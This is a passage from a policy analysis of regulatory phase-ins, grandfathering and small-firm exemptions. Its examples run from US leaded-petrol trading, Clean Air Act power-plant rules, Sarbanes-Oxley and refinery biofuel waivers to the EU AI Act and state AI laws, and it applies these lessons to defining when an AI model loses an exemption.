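| July 1985 | 0.5 in leaded petrol | Trading and banking |
| January 1986 | 0.1 in leaded petrol | Refineries may use or sell what they have banked |
| January 1988 | 0.1 in leaded petrol | None |
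| January 1996 | Lead banned | None |

The 1979 limit averaged leaded and unleaded petrol together, so a refinery could comply by making more unleaded while leaving its leaded petrol unchanged, or even adding more lead to it. EPA closed this gap in 1982 by counting only leaded petrol in the average.

The Reagan administration had considered relaxing the limits before EPA tightened them. Small refineries wanted looser limits because they lacked the equipment to replace lost octane. But some large refiners had already invested in that equipment and realised that a looser rule would help their competitors. Trading allowed EPA to tighten the rule and still offer the small firms some relief. *Leading the Charge*, a history of the episode, argues that the savings from trading mattered most because they helped create agreement on the stricter rule.

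Trading let refineries meet the limit as a group. If one made a million gallons with 0.9 grams of lead per gallon, another could make a million with 1.3, and together they would average 1.1. The second refinery paid the first for the difference. The share of lead traded rose from about 7% in the third quarter of 1983 to more than 50% in the second quarter of 1987.

By 1984 the limit of 1.1 grams looked too weak. When EPA (1985) announced stricter limits, it expected refiners to use 35.7 billion grams of lead in 1988, 67% more than it had predicted in 1982, partly because drivers were putting leaded petrol into cars that needed unleaded. According to GAO, the agency had considered either cutting the limit to 0.1 grams in 1986 or lowering it in gradual steps until January 1988. EPA chose the earlier date and added banking to make it easier to meet.

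### Banking as a phase-in that firms design themselves

Under banking, a refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed in 1985 could save the difference and use or sell it up to the end of 1987. GAO's *Vehicle Emissions* (1986) gives the example of a refinery that makes 100,000 gallons of leaded petrol in the second quarter of 1985, when the limit is 1.1 grams a gallon, so it may use 110,000 grams of lead. It uses 100,000 and banks 10,000. In the next quarter the limit is 0.5 grams a gallon and it makes 50,000 gallons, which allows it 25,000 grams. With the banked 10,000 it can use 35,000 grams, or 0.7 grams a gallon, and still comply.

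Refiners began to save as soon as they could. According to GAO's preliminary figures, they deposited 3.4 billion grams in the first quarter of 1985 and 5 billion in the second, just before the limit fell. By the end of the year the total was 10.6 billion, more than the 9.1 billion EPA had assumed in its most optimistic forecast.

The legal limit fell in two sharp steps, from 1.1 to 0.5 and then to 0.1, but the actual lead content of petrol fell more smoothly. It was below the limit in 1985 and above it in 1986 and 1987, while refineries that needed time to install equipment used lead rights they had saved or bought. Banking works as a phase-in because a refiner that can remove a gram of lead for two cents today, and expects to pay five cents next year, will remove it today and save the right for later. When enough refiners do this, the cost of removing a gram evens out over time and the quantity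 of lead falls gradually. This is close to the best path in Williams's model when every gram does the same harm.

Prices for lead rights fit this account, typically rising from under one cent a gram before banking to between two and five cents afterwards. Refiners apparently already valued lead at what it would be worth under the 1986 limit. The evidence is thin, because EPA kept no full record of prices.

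Banking has two advantages over an ordinary phase-in. Refineries that needed more time revealed it by buying rights, so EPA didn't have to identify them. They also had to earn the extra time by cutting lead early or buy it from a competitor that had. With an ordinary delay, the public would have borne the whole burden. On paper, banking added no lead over the three years, because every extra gram in 1986 or 1987 matched one that a refinery had left out in 1985.

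EPA forecast that banking would save refiners up to $226 million, about a fifth of the cost of meeting the 0.1 limit. Newell and Rogers think the savings were probably higher, because refiners banked more than the forecast assumed. Trading seems to have saved hundreds of millions more. These estimates are based on forecasts and scattered prices, not measured differences in what refineries spent. Still, refineries would be unlikely to trade so much if it saved them nothing.

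The best statistical evidence is about investment. Kerr and Newell (2001), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, followed 378 US refineries from 1971 to 1995 and recorded when each one installed isomerisation, a process that raises octane without lead. When the rules were 10% stricter, a refinery was about 40% more likely to install it. In years when the rules were flexible, so that refineries did not each have to comply alone, installation was more concentrated among those that could do it cheaply, and small, simple refineries were much less likely to install it.

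Theory predicts this pattern, since refineries with high costs could buy rights instead of equipment. However, Kerr and Newell counted most of the 1970s as flexible years along with the trading years, so their comparison isn't purely between trading and no trading. It also doesn't show that trading led to more investment overall. Newell and Rogers point out that a rigid standard might have produced more investment by forcing every refinery to act, but at a higher cost for the same reduction in lead.

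The whole programme accounted for about 36% of the fall in lead from petrol between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. Most of the rest came from drivers replacing old cars. Newell and Rogers put the benefits at roughly ten times the costs.

### Cheating, and an agency that was not ready for it

A refinery could create valuable lead rights by reporting too little lead or too much petrol in its quarterly report. Over four quarters in 1983 and 1984, employees at one company overstated its output, and the refinery used about 300 million grams more lead than the rules allowed. The company discovered and reported this. The extra lead was worth perhaps $3 million at the prices of the time, and the proposed fine was about $2.6 million, so the fine alone would hardly have deterred anyone. Prosecutors also indicted the employees.

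Banking made false rights more valuable and brought in many new participants. Service stations found that they could earn rights by adding alcohol to leaded petrol, which increased the gallons without adding lead. About 300 of these blenders were reporting trades at the start of 1985, and about 600 a year later, compared with some 250 ordinary refineries. Some of this blending was useful, because alcohol was a cheap substitute for lead. But the blenders' reports were full of mistakes, and EPA had one employee checking reports by hand and two part-timers entering them into a computer.

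GAO examined 374 reports from the second quarter of 1985 and found errors in 35% of them. Uncorrected, the errors would have created about 5 million grams of false rights, or about 0.1% of the 5 billion grams that refineries banked that quarter. But GAO could find only mistakes that were visible on paper, and EPA had no requirement to check whether the reported petrol and lead figures were true. One refiner kept calculating its rights with the old limit of 1.1 grams after the limit had fallen to 0.5, and sold some of them before EPA noticed. EPA's correction left the refiner's account overdrawn by 428,000 grams.

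By June 1986, six months after the period for earning rights ended, EPA still had no policy for punishing banking violations. It had planned for a few large offenders, but most turned out to be small refiners with small amounts of lead, and false rights could pass through several owners before anyone spotted them. EPA issued 71 notices of violation up to the end of 1986, with proposed penalties of $17.8 million. In 1987 it issued only 17, but the proposed penalties exceeded $54 million. Newell and Rogers report that violations fell as audits increased, and they suggest that EPA could have avoided much of the trouble by limiting trading to ordinary refineries.

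Cheating did not outweigh the programme's benefits, at least on the evidence that EPA and GAO collected. But Williams's point about enforcement capacity applies especially to banking. An agency that lets firms earn credits for early action needs auditors and penalties in place before firms bank any, because it may otherwise have to take credits away from buyers who did nothing wrong.

### Where averaging is dangerous

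Averaging worked for lead because the harm depends mainly on the total amount used. A gram from one refinery does about as much damage as a gram from another, since where petrol is burned has little to do with where it was refined. If one refinery uses a million grams more and another uses a million fewer, the total harm hardly changes. *Marketable Permits*, guidance from ACUS, a US government body that advises agencies on procedure, warns that trading is less suitable when side effects such as local concentrations of harm are difficult to manage.

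Trading safety credits can make a single catastrophic failure more likely. Suppose two laboratories store the same dangerous virus, and a regulator scores their security from 0 to 10. At a score of 5, each has a 1% chance of a theft in any year, so the chance of at least one theft is about 2%. One laboratory then raises its score to 9, which cuts its risk to 0.1%, and sells the credit to the other, which drops to 1 and has a 30% risk. Their average score is still 5, but the chance of at least one theft has risen to about 30%. A thief who can choose between them will raise the risk further by going to the weaker one.

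Nobody can measure the chance of a rare disaster well enough to issue credits for it. If someone could, the laboratories could in principle trade the probabilities themselves, because small, independent risks roughly add up. Regulators can measure safeguards such as locks, tests and staff, but doubling these doesn't necessarily halve the risk.

Banking credits for early compliance fails for the same reason. A refinery that removed extra lead in 1985 offset some of the harm from the extra lead it used in 1986, but a laboratory's excellent security this year does nothing to reduce the damage if someone steals the virus next year. A powerful AI model's weights are like the virus, because a single theft is enough to cause the damage.

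Such risks are closer to Williams's threshold case, where the regulator should not phase in the quantity. If a firm needs more time to install an essential safeguard, the regulator can require it to stop or scale down the dangerous activity until the safeguard works. The regulator can still allow some flexibility above a minimum that every site must meet on its own. In the example, a minimum score of 5 would have ruled out the trade, and the laboratories could still have decided how to reach that score.

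## What to do about plants, products and models that already exist

A lead time determines when a rule starts to bind. The regulator still has to decide what happens to everything already in use on that date, and it has four options.

Permanently exempting existing units avoids expensive retrofits and wins over many of their owners, and it does little damage if the units soon wear out. Exempting them only until someone modifies them is based on Shavell's point that upgrades cost less during a renovation. A later compliance deadline for existing units gives owners time to earn back what they spent and limits how long the harm can last. Applying the rules to all units immediately makes sense where a failure would be disastrous, or where complying costs no more for an old unit than for a new one, as with a duty to report accidents.

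The US Clean Air Act exempted existing power plants unless their owners modified them. Economists have been measuring the results since the 1980s.

### Old power plants that did not retire

In 1970 Congress gave EPA the power to set emission limits for new plants. A new coal plant could emit at most 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat from its fuel. Existing plants stayed under state rules, which were usually looser. In 1977 Congress widened the gap by effectively requiring new coal plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust.

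Supporters expected the old plants to close on schedule and cleaner ones to replace them. According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), utilities had built coal plants to last 30 to 40 years. By the early 1980s they could refurbish an old plant to keep it in regular operation, which became more attractive than building a new one. The National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006) lists the controls on large coal units in 2004. Units with 45% of the capacity had neither a scrubber nor any of the listed controls for nitrogen oxides.

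Stavins (2005) argues in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* that strict standards for new machines delay replacement by making it more expensive. If new machines would have been cleaner than old ones anyway, tightening their standard can raise total pollution for a while.

The 1981 US car emission standards applied only to new cars, and at first they increased some emissions. Stavins reports a study by the economist Howard Gruenspecht, which found that the standards reduced new car sales by 2% to 5% over five years because some drivers kept their old cars. Over the first four years, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1% higher than they would have been without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2% higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell from the start. By 1990, enough old cars had worn out that carbon monoxide emissions were 4.5% below the level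 expected without the standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were 15% below.

Power plants wear out much more slowly. One study that Stavins cites found that regulation raised the average age of plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983, although age mostly had no significant effect on emissions. Another found that utilities used their old plants more heavily. Scrubbers cost money to operate, so a utility with spare capacity could save by cutting output at its new, clean plant first.

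*Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy* (Heutel, 2010) estimates what would have happened without the exemption. In its model, the owner of each boiler decides every year whether to keep or replace it, whether to add a scrubber, and whether to burn cleaner coal. Heutel fitted the model to data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995, 87% of which were exempt at the start. Exempt boilers were also older, which made it hard to separate the effect of the exemption from that of age, so Heutel relied on boilers roughly 15 to 25 years old, an age range that included both exempt and non-exempt boilers.

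The model predicts that if the exemption had ended in 1985, owners would have scrapped about 350 more boilers in the first year, and sulphur dioxide emissions in 1995 would have been 60% lower. The 60% figure depends heavily on how the model represents the rule. The main version treats it as a charge on emissions per unit of fuel, which an owner can't reduce by running the boiler less. With a charge on total emissions, owners run old boilers less instead of replacing them, and emissions fall by only about 5%. Heutel prefers the main version because the actual standards limited the rate of emissions. Some utilities may also have lobbied for their boilers to count as old, which would bias the estimates in a direction nobody can determine.

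Heutel also tested what happens if the exemption stays and the standard for new boilers becomes 10% stricter. Owners replace fewer old boilers, as Stavins's theory predicts, but emissions still end up 10% lower after ten years. The owners forgo new coal boilers, which pollute more than new gas or oil ones. So a strict standard for new plants slowed replacement, but it probably didn't increase pollution.

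The newest study, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025), finds larger harm. It uses data on state sulphur dioxide rules to separate the effect of the federal exemption from that of local limits. The exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, or 48 days. By a rough calculation, the extra sulphur dioxide causes up to $2.5 billion in damage a year.

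The studies mostly agree that exempt plants lasted longer, but they agree less on how much extra pollution resulted. Stavins would replace such exemptions with emissions trading that covers plants of every age, as the US sulphur dioxide programme did from 1995. Trading doesn't suit catastrophic risks, so for those the regulator still has to choose a date or a trigger for old units.

Stavins adds that exempt firms, given their cost advantage, may even ask for stricter standards on newcomers. So if an incumbent's own plants would be exempt from a strict rule, its support is weak evidence that the rule is well designed.

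### What happened when modifying a plant ended its exemption

Congress had foreseen that owners might rebuild old plants indefinitely. Under New Source Review, a programme it created in 1977, an existing plant must meet the standards for new ones if its owner makes a "major modification" that increases emissions. Routine maintenance doesn't count, but utilities and EPA argued for decades about which projects were routine.

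Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, recount the dispute. In 1988 EPA decided that a Wisconsin utility's plan to overhaul several coal units was a major modification, and a court agreed in 1990. In 1999 the Department of Justice, acting for EPA, sued seven utility companies and the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority over work going back 15 to 20 years, seeking penalties of up to $27,500 per day of violation. The utilities replied that they had only replaced worn parts.

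A case from 2000 shows how the trigger could discourage improvements. Detroit Edison wanted to replace failing turbine blades with a newer design that would save fuel and make the plant more reliable. An EPA regional administrator ruled that this was a major modification. The company agreed to limit the plant's output to its previous level to avoid the full requirements.

EPA went to the other extreme in 2003 with a rule that treated replacement work as routine if it cost no more than 20% of the plant's capital cost in one year. Bushnell and Wolfram thought this effectively removed the risk of a forced retrofit. An owner who spent just under the limit every year could replace nearly all of a plant's value in five years. A federal court struck the rule down in 2006.

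To measure the trigger's effect, Bushnell and Wolfram compared coal plants that had scrubbers with those that didn't. Scrubbers were the most expensive equipment a review could require, so plants that already had them risked much less from one. The data covered nearly 900 generating units at more than 300 plants, and the comparison focused on 1998 to 2002, when EPA was enforcing the trigger most actively.

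In the preferred sample, capital spending at the exposed plants fell by 6.1% relative to the others. This result is somewhat fragile, because a simpler calculation on the same plants gave a smaller drop that could have been chance. Spending on operations and maintenance showed no clear change. Neither did fuel efficiency, and the data were precise enough to rule out even a 1% loss. The published version, *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012), also found less capital investment at vulnerable plants but no discernible effect on other inputs or on emissions.

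The industry had called New Source Review the greatest barrier to efficiency at existing plants. These results make that look exaggerated, but five years may be too short for neglect to show in machinery that lasts for decades. The trigger also achieved little of what Congress wanted. Only six plants in the 2006 study installed scrubbers in 1998 or later, several of them because of the lawsuits. Owners who can avoid a trigger by doing slightly less work will mostly do so.

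### The rush to buy before the date

Exempting old units can also lead firms to buy more of them just before the rule starts. From 2007, new heavy trucks in the United States had to meet stricter emission standards that made them more expensive, while trucks already on the road were exempt. *Anticipation and environmental regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2018) found a spike in sales just before the standard took effect and a slump of similar size just after it. Buyers brought forward 31,164 purchases. The extra pollution over those trucks' lifetimes did up to $118 million in damage, or about $3,800 per truck.

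The matching slump suggests that most of these buyers would have bought a truck soon anyway. The rule changed which engine they got.

Industry estimates of the rush are higher. Smith and Lockridge (2007), in *2007 Truck Market*, reported an analysts' estimate of around 55,000 trucks, and NADA, the US dealers' association, cites a survey estimate of 104,077. Dealers have an interest in showing that standards disrupt their market, and a simple count can include trucks that firms would have bought early for other reasons. Lam and Bausell (2007) found a similar rush a few years earlier, when heavy truck production in the United States and Canada rose by 20% to 23% in the six months before a previous diesel standard.

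The consultancy ERM (2022) found no sign that buying ahead affected jobs in truck manufacturing around the standards of 2004, 2007, 2010 and 2014. This is consistent with the sales figures, because manufacturers can meet a short spike in demand with overtime or stock.

Buyers don't rush to buy the old product if the new one is better for them. An analyst quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking calculated that a 2014 truck driven 100,000 miles a year would burn 2,900 fewer gallons than an older one, but cost about $6,000 more. Even at $2 a gallon, the savings would nearly cover the extra price within a year, so a fleet would do better to wait for the new model than to stock up on the old one.

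Regulators can also remove the incentive to rush by choosing an earlier cut-off. For toxic air pollutants, US law treats a plant as new if construction starts after EPA first proposes the standard, as a federal appeals court explained (D.C. Circuit, 2024). A firm therefore gains nothing by hurrying to start construction once it has read the proposal. The drawback is that it has to design the plant before it knows the final standard, which may differ from the proposal.

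### What the EU AI Act does with existing models and systems

The EU's AI Act combines several of these options. It separates general-purpose models, which can do many tasks, from high-risk systems, which serve purposes such as hiring or form part of a regulated product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and moved some of its dates. The rules below include those changes.

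| Already on the market | Before | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 | Comply only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Comply only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The date for their type | Comply by 2 August 2030, even without a change |
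| Systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026 | Mark their output by 2 December 2026 |

The original Act set the date for general-purpose models. Summaries of the amendments by two law firms, Cuatrecasas (*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and Orrick (*EU AI Act Update*, 2026), list no change to that date.

The start date of the rules for high-risk systems in listed uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The exemption depends on the same date, so providers also gained another 16 months to put a system on the market and keep it exempt. A regulator who postpones a rule can avoid this by leaving the exemption's cut-off date unchanged.

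The amendment also settled what counts as an existing system. According to Cuatrecasas, a provider of high-risk AI needs to have lawfully placed only one unit of a type and model on the market before the date. It can then sell any number of further units without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. The truck exemption was narrower, since it covered only trucks bought before the deadline.

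Providers of older generative AI systems had only four extra months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking their output. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that the extra time did not apply to the Act's other transparency duties, such as those for systems that interact directly with people. The extension was close to ideal because it was short and covered one technical task.

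### How far AI models resemble power plants

AI models differ from plants and trucks most in how long they last. Frontier developers often replace their leading models within months, so an exemption for an unchanged model should stop mattering much sooner than one for a coal plant. New models, like the 2014 trucks, are also usually better than the ones they replace, and most users will want to switch. But a short life also makes a later compliance date more generous than it looks. A general-purpose model released in July 2025 has two years to comply, and many such models will be out of wide use by then.

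High-risk systems may be more like power plants. A company that has built its hiring process around a piece of software, or a factory that has installed a machine with an AI safety component, may keep it for many years. The exemption then gives the provider a reason to leave the design unchanged, even where a redesign would make the system safer.

Some users will also prefer an old model because it lacks the new safeguards. If a rule requires developers to block help with making weapons, the people most eager to keep using an exempt model will include those who want that help. If the developer has published the model's weights, people can keep using copies long after the developer stops supporting them.

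Unlike a power plant, an existing model can be used to make its successors. Developers routinely train a finished model further on new data, which usually costs far less than training from scratch. They can also train a new model on the outputs of an old one. If the resulting models inherit the old model's exemption, the exemption can last years longer than the original model, even though no single version stays in use for long.

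A coming deadline also encourages developers to release models early, as it encouraged people to buy trucks early. The trucks bought early were ordinary trucks with the older engine, but a developer in a hurry might shorten its safety testing. The rule could therefore make the last models released before the deadline less safe than they would have been without it. This is a prediction from the incentives, and the size of the effect would depend on how much the new duties cost. If they cost little, few developers will rearrange a launch to avoid them.

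### Defining "modified" for an AI model

Closing these gaps requires a definition of "modified" that developers can't easily work around. An obvious candidate is the amount of further training, since developers can count compute. Suppose a model took $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train and loses its exemption after any update that uses more than 10% of that, or $5 \times 10^{24}$. A developer could add 80% to the original training through ten updates of $4 \times 10^{24}$ each, none of which would reach the limit. EPA's 20% rule had the same flaw, because the allowance reset every year. If the regulator counts all further training since the cut-off date, the second update already exceeds the limit.

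Compute isn't enough by itself, because a small amount of training can remove a model's safeguards, and giving a model new software tools may take no training at all. The definition should therefore also cover what the model can do. An exempt model would count as modified if, compared with the version on the market at the cut-off date, any of the following were true:

- its further training since then exceeded a set share of the original compute;
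- it performed materially better on tests of the dangerous abilities that the rule addresses;
- its safeguards were weaker, or its developer had opened it to a riskier use.

Any separate model built from the exempt model's weights, or trained mainly on its outputs, would count as new from the day it is released.

Changes that only reduce risk should never end an exemption. Otherwise a developer might leave a security flaw unrepaired to keep its exemption, just as Detroit Edison gave up the full benefit of its better turbine blades to keep its own. The developer should have to show that a change only reduces risk. A quick ruling from the regulator would help, because utilities spent years not knowing which repairs would end their exemptions.

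All these comparisons need a baseline, so the regulator could exempt a model only if its developer stores a copy and files test results at the cut-off date. This is a modest burden, but even exempt models would undergo some testing. Because the tests are imprecise, the regulator would have to decide in advance how large an improvement counts, and some borderline cases would still be disputed.

The definition would matter less if exemptions also expired. Shavell's proposed time limit for old power plants is easier to apply to AI models, because a one-year limit would let a developer collect most of a typical model's lifetime earnings. The cut-off should be the day the regulator proposes the rule, so that nobody gains by releasing a model early. Regulators can't recall weights that people have already downloaded when an exemption expires, so a developer should have to meet the new standard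 before publishing an exempt model's weights.

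## Exemptions and extra time for small firms

An exemption for old plants can phase out gradually as the plants close, but an exemption for small firms does not, because new small firms keep appearing.

Regulators grant these exemptions mainly because part of the cost of complying is fixed. A firm has to write procedures, buy software and hire someone who understands the rule, however little it sells. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) cites a survey of what companies spend on internal work to comply with US audit rules. Those with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion averaged $1 million to $1.3 million, and those with more than $10 billion averaged about $1.8 million. At those rates, a company with revenue of $1 billion that spends $1 million is spending 0.1% of its revenue, compared with less than 0.01% for a company with revenue of $20 billion that spends $1.8 million.

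Whether small firms should get lighter treatment depends on how much harm they can do. If a firm a tenth of the size can do only a tenth of the harm, but prevention costs it nearly as much, each dollar it spends prevents far less harm and a lighter duty may be sensible. That reason for a lighter duty disappears if the small firm can do as much harm as the large one, because each dollar then prevents just as much.

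A regulator can give small firms a later deadline, lighter requirements or a full exemption. It can offer this relief to all firms below a size threshold or judge each firm's hardship separately. A threshold costs little to administer, and firms can easily predict whether they qualify, but they can also arrange to stay under it. Judging firms separately lets the regulator account for their circumstances, but officials need good information to do this, and the process encourages lobbying.

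### The $75 million line in US audit rules

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 makes the managers of a listed company assess its internal controls, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. It also requires the company's outside auditor to test those controls and give an opinion, known as an attestation.

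The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, first proposed that every listed company comply from September 2003. Small companies objected, and the SEC gave more time to those with a public float (the market value of the shares that outsiders own) below $75 million. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2008), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, list the successive deadlines as April 2005, July 2005, July 2006, July 2007 and December 2007. The last applied only to the managers' assessment, and the auditor's attestation was due a year later. The SEC kept postponing the attestation until July 2010, when Congress permanently exempted these companies from it. Larger companies had been complying since November 2004.

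Small companies paid a larger share of their revenue for audits under Sarbanes-Oxley than large ones did. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* found that, among companies that filed reports on their controls, the median audit fee in 2004 was 1.14% of revenue for those with a market value up to $75 million and 0.13% for those above $1 billion.

Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the $75 million line to estimate the rule's effects. Companies just above the line had to comply, while similar companies just below it could wait, so the rule probably explains most of the differences that followed. Companies that complied reported more conservative earnings, meaning they were less inclined to overstate their profits. Their audit fees also doubled in the first year, as Gao and colleagues report from an earlier version of the study. Iliev concluded that, on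 balance, compliance reduced the market value of small firms.

A company's share price doesn't reflect any benefit to other investors, who may trust the whole market more when fewer companies misreport. The first year was also unusually expensive. Managers had little guidance, few auditors knew the new rule, and the original audit standard was more demanding than the one that replaced it in 2007. According to one study that GAO cites, audit fees rose by more than 50% when a company lost its exemption between 2004 and 2007. In GAO's own sample of 98 companies from 2019 to 2023, the median rise was 13%, or $219,000. The samples differ, but GAO had already found in 2013 that attestation costs had fallen for companies of all sizes. The drop in costs supports a later compliance date more than a permanent exemption, because small companies that waited a few years would have paid less.

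Investors' losses are harder to estimate. According to SEC figures in the GAO report, small exempt companies had to correct material errors in their published accounts at a rate of 2.5% a year between 2014 and 2016, compared with 2.7% for the next size up, which needed an attestation. The rate was 4% for recently listed companies, which a 2012 law exempts for up to five years, though young companies may make more mistakes anyway. Attestation also misses many problems. In another study in the report, auditors had warned about weak controls at only 34% of the companies whose accounts later proved unreliable.

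The exemption probably cost investors something, but not much. Outside shareholders also can't lose more than their shares are worth, so a company with a float of $50 million can cost them at most $50 million.

### Companies that stayed small on purpose

Gao and colleagues tested whether companies kept themselves below the $75 million threshold. They compared companies under the threshold with slightly larger ones that already had to comply, leaving out any with a market value above $150 million. The larger companies had little reason to shrink back under $75 million, because for most of the period they could leave the stricter group only if their revenue and float both stayed below $25 million for two years. The researchers measured how the gap between the two groups changed from 1999–2001, before the Act, to 2003–2005, using 6,946 observations, each covering one company for one year.

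The exemption made small companies about 8.5 percentage points more likely to have a float under $75 million a year later. They invested less, paid more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. The SEC measured float on the last business day of the second quarter, and in that quarter these companies released more bad news and reported lower earnings. Companies close to the threshold did more of this than companies far below it.

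The lost investment is the most worrying effect, because it can reduce jobs and output. But the study doesn't establish whether the exemption was worthwhile overall. It also doesn't establish whether managers were saving their shareholders money or protecting themselves from scrutiny.

The rule on leaving the stricter group made this kind of avoidance worse, because a company that crossed the threshold by accident was stuck in that group. Regulators can make avoidance harder by measuring over longer periods, since a company can depress its share price for a day much more easily than for two years. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to average share prices over ten business days, and to move a company into or out of the top category only after two consecutive years, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal* (2026).

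The same proposal would greatly widen the exemption, which Congress and the SEC had already extended twice since 2010, to recently listed companies and to companies with low revenue. Under the proposal, only companies that have a float of at least $2 billion and have been reporting for at least five years would need an attestation. About 81% of companies would be exempt, though they account for 6.5% of the total float. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* gives the newly exempt share as 26.7%. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected that Congress had meant relief for young companies to be temporary, and that the proposal would make it the permanent default.

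The 6.5% figure is a fair defence of the plan, since it suggests that most investors' money would stay under the full rule. The argument from fixed costs is much weaker for a company with a float of $1.5 billion, which can afford another $219,000 in audit fees.

### Hardship waivers for small refineries

US refiners must blend set amounts of renewable fuel, such as ethanol, into petrol and diesel, or buy credits from someone who has blended more. Congress exempted small refineries until 2011 and let them petition for more relief afterwards on grounds of "disproportionate economic hardship", which it did not define. A small refinery processes no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day, whoever owns it. EPA acknowledges in its *August 31, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) that many belong to multinationals. Refineries owned by Marathon Petroleum and Chevron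 received exemptions on August 31, according to BIC Magazine's *EPA grants 1.76 billion biofuel exemptions, weighs shifting obligations to larger refiners*.

Officials have never settled what counts as hardship. In 2009 the Department of Energy found that biofuel quotas did not cause disproportionate hardship at any small refinery. Congress told it to look again and to ask the refineries, and in 2011 the department found such hardship at 14. The main difference was that the second study allowed for the possibility that refineries buying credits pay more than those that blend the fuel themselves.

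The number of waivers has since varied with changes of government and court rulings. GAO counted eight for each of 2013 and 2014. At the time, EPA and the Department of Energy generally required a refinery to show both that the quotas placed an unusually heavy burden on it and that they threatened its survival. Congress asked the department to recommend a half exemption when only one of these was true, and under the first Trump administration, EPA granted full exemptions when the department recommended half. The volume of exempted fuel grew from about 2 billion gallons for 2013 to 17 billion for 2017.

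Under President Biden, EPA denied every pending petition for an exemption. It reasoned that refiners recover the price of credits by charging more for fuel, so none of them suffered hardship. In 2024 a federal appeals court struck down the 2022 denials, partly because EPA hadn't shown that each refinery recovered its costs. The second Trump administration then began granting exemptions again.

| Date of decision | Petitions | Full exemption | Half exemption | Denied or ineligible |
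|---|---|---|---|---|
| April and June 2022 | 105 | 0 | 0 | 105 |
| July 2023 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| August 2025 | 175 | 63 | 77 | 35 |
| November 2025 | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 31 August 2026 | 34 | 18 | 11 | 5 |

More than half of the petitions that EPA (2025) decided in August 2025 concerned 2016 to 2021, the same years that the 2022 denials covered. A refinery manager planning an investment could not have predicted the outcome from the refinery's finances alone.

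EPA's delays made this worse. The agency has 90 days to decide an exemption petition, but in five of the nine years GAO analysed, it took more than 200 days to decide most petitions. Some refineries bought credits to comply and received an exemption years later. ALL4's *U.S. EPA Processes Renewable Fuel Standard Small Refinery Exemption Backlog* explains that EPA returned their credits, but the credits had expired. Refineries that had held off buying credits kept their money.

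A waiver shifts the burden to someone else. When EPA exempts a refinery from its renewable fuel quota, farmers and ethanol producers sell less unless EPA raises other refiners' quotas, in which case those refiners pay. In March 2026, EPA decided to reallocate 70% of the exemptions for 2023 to 2025 to other refiners. The American Petroleum Institute complained in Rigzone's *EPA Adopts New RFS, Leaves Out Renewable Power* that this rewarded exempt refineries at the expense of the majority.

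EPA had expected to exempt about 990 million credits for 2025, but in August it exempted 1.76 billion. At roughly $2 a credit, the exemptions are worth about $3.5 billion to 29 refineries. EPA now proposes to reallocate the full amount to other refiners, which would add the difference of about 770 million credits to their quotas, according to Mondaq's *EPA Issues Decisions On Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026). The increase would either be split evenly between 2026 and 2027 or fall entirely in 2027. Comments are due by 4 December 2026, according to BIC Magazine's *EPA proposes full reallocation of refinery biofuel exemptions* (2026). A final rule is therefore very unlikely before the 2026 compliance year ends, so refiners still don't know what they owe for that year.

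Much of this relief may also be unnecessary. EPA still believes that refiners in competitive markets generally recover the cost of credits in fuel prices. If so, an exempt refinery sells at a price that includes the cost of credits it never had to buy, and the waiver is mostly profit. EPA says it lacks the local price data to check this refinery by refinery, so it relies mainly on a Department of Energy score. The score's test of whether the quotas threaten a refinery's survival assumes that the refinery recovers none of the cost of credits. EPA admits that this assumption probably overstates the cost. Outsiders can't check the decisions because the reasons are in confidential appendices.

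EPA's *RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* describes a milder measure for 2020, a schedule that gave small refineries more time to hand in their credits and a wider choice of which credits to use. Extra time helps a refinery that is short of cash but leaves its quota in place, so nobody else has to make up the difference.

### Revenue and compute thresholds in AI laws

Some thresholds in the main AI laws depend on the developer as well as the model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting later fine-tuning. All these developers must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Only those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send California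 summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. When Governor Hochul signed the bill that December, she and the legislators agreed to replace this spending threshold with California's revenue test.

California counts affiliates' revenue, which avoids the problem seen with refineries, where a small unit of a huge company could qualify as small. But revenue is a poor measure of what an AI developer can afford. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing yet is small under both laws, although it could easily pay for a safety team. New York's original test, which was based on spending, would have covered such a laboratory.

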